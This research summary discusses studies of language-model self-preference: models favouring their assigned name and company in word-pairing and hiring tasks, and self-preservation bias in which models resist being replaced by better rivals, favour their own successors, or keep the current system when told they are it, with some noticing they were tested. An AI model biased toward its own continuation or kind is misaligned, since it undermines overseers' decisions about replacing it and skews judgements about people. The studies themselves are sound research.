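Language models seem to favour AI writing when they aren't told who wrote it, and to rate it lower when they are told an AI did. If they preferred AI as a kind, the label "AI-authored" should have raised their ratings. A preference for a familiar style explains the first result and a bias learned from human readers explains the second, and neither requires a model to classify itself as an AI. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

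### A preference for an assigned name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model's idea of itself affects its preferences. The models had no passages to compare, so writing style cannot explain the main results. In one task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "hate", and wrote one of two names after each. If GPT-4o wrote "GPT" after the pleasant words and "Gemini" after the unpleasant ones, it favoured its own name.

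GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all showed this preference strongly on their companies' public websites. But GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers used the API that software developers use. The website's hidden instructions apparently begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API has no such instructions. The researchers then supplied a name themselves, sometimes a false one.

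| Name that the prompt gave GPT-4o | Share of words it assigned in GPT's favour rather than Gemini's |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| ChatGPT | 94% |
| Gemini | 0.2% |

The preference followed the name in the prompt, not the model's real identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, although calling it ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without reversing it. Models even came to prefer "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, when the prompt gave them that name.

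The preference also extended to the companies behind the names. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google when the prompt called it ChatGPT, and Google over OpenAI when the prompt gave it a rival's name. In tests that imitated real decisions, it rated a job applicant who praised ChatGPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it had Gemini's name, it slightly preferred the applicant who praised Gemini. These differences are small, but they could matter when an employer is choosing between two similar candidates.

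To test whether merely reading a name might make a model like it, Lehr and colleagues told some models "You are not ChatGPT". This did not produce the same preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model, so what a model is told about its identity matters, not just whether the name appears.

To test whether the models were playing a part, Lehr and colleagues also told them to be neutral and unbiased. The preference hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because a model playing a part might keep playing it despite that instruction. In another test, however, models with no assigned name still paired words like "me" with pleasant words. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that models associate the self with good things before anyone tells them who they are. That association could easily come from training on human writing, since people tend to think well of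 themselves.

If a chimpanzee shows that it can put itself in a category when its choices switch with the colour of its mark, then these models can do so too, but the prompt has to tell them which category. When the prompt didn't give GPT-4o a name, it showed no more preference for GPT than for rival models, so it apparently had no stable view of which model it was. One sentence was enough to reverse GPT-4o's preferences, whereas a bird raised by another species may keep its preferences for years.

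The names also belonged to particular products and companies. A model that prefers ChatGPT to Gemini is choosing one AI over another, which does not show whether it would side with AI against humans. Lehr and colleagues do not claim that the models have a human sense of self.

### Successors and rivals

A model's preference for its own name might extend to a newer model with the same name. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace them. They used published test scores, and each model answered under its own name. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials. It endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rival company's model, in only 27 per cent, even though Claude's scores were better than its own.

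GPT-5.1 also preferred its successor, GPT-5.2, to outside models. Its stated reasons included "ecosystem compatibility", meaning that the new model would fit in with the company's existing products. A human manager might well give the same reason for staying with a supplier, so the preference could reflect ordinary caution about switching.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, in 51 to 100 per cent of trials depending on the challenger, and accepted some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training had made it too willing to give way. Its behaviour suggests that having a name does not automatically make a model loyal to its product family.

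In a larger experiment with invented scores, researchers tested models for favouritism by reversing their roles. They told a model that it was the system already in use and asked whether to replace it with a slightly better one. They then gave it the same scores but told it that it was the proposed replacement. If the model chose to keep the old system only when it was that system, its role had affected its judgement. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 per cent.

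Describing the newcomer as an updated version of the current model made Qwen3-30B less biased, while mentioning a competitor made it more biased. In the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, describing the newcomer as an update reduced the rate of biased choices from 33 to 17 per cent. Presenting a successor as a continuation of the current model may therefore make the model more likely to accept it. More reasoning also reduced the bias, as in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but some models detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their answers.

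Migliarini and colleagues can't say whether Gemini's preference came from what it had learned about product families or from deliberate training by its developer. Some of the gap between 89 and 27 per cent may also reflect the two challengers' different scores. Researchers could check this by swapping the challengers' names but not their scores. If Gemini still preferred whichever model was called Gemini 3 Pro, the name would be the reason. They could then tell Gemini that it was Claude, as Lehr and colleagues did. If it began to favour Claude's successors, its preference would depend on the name in the prompt rather than on which model it was.
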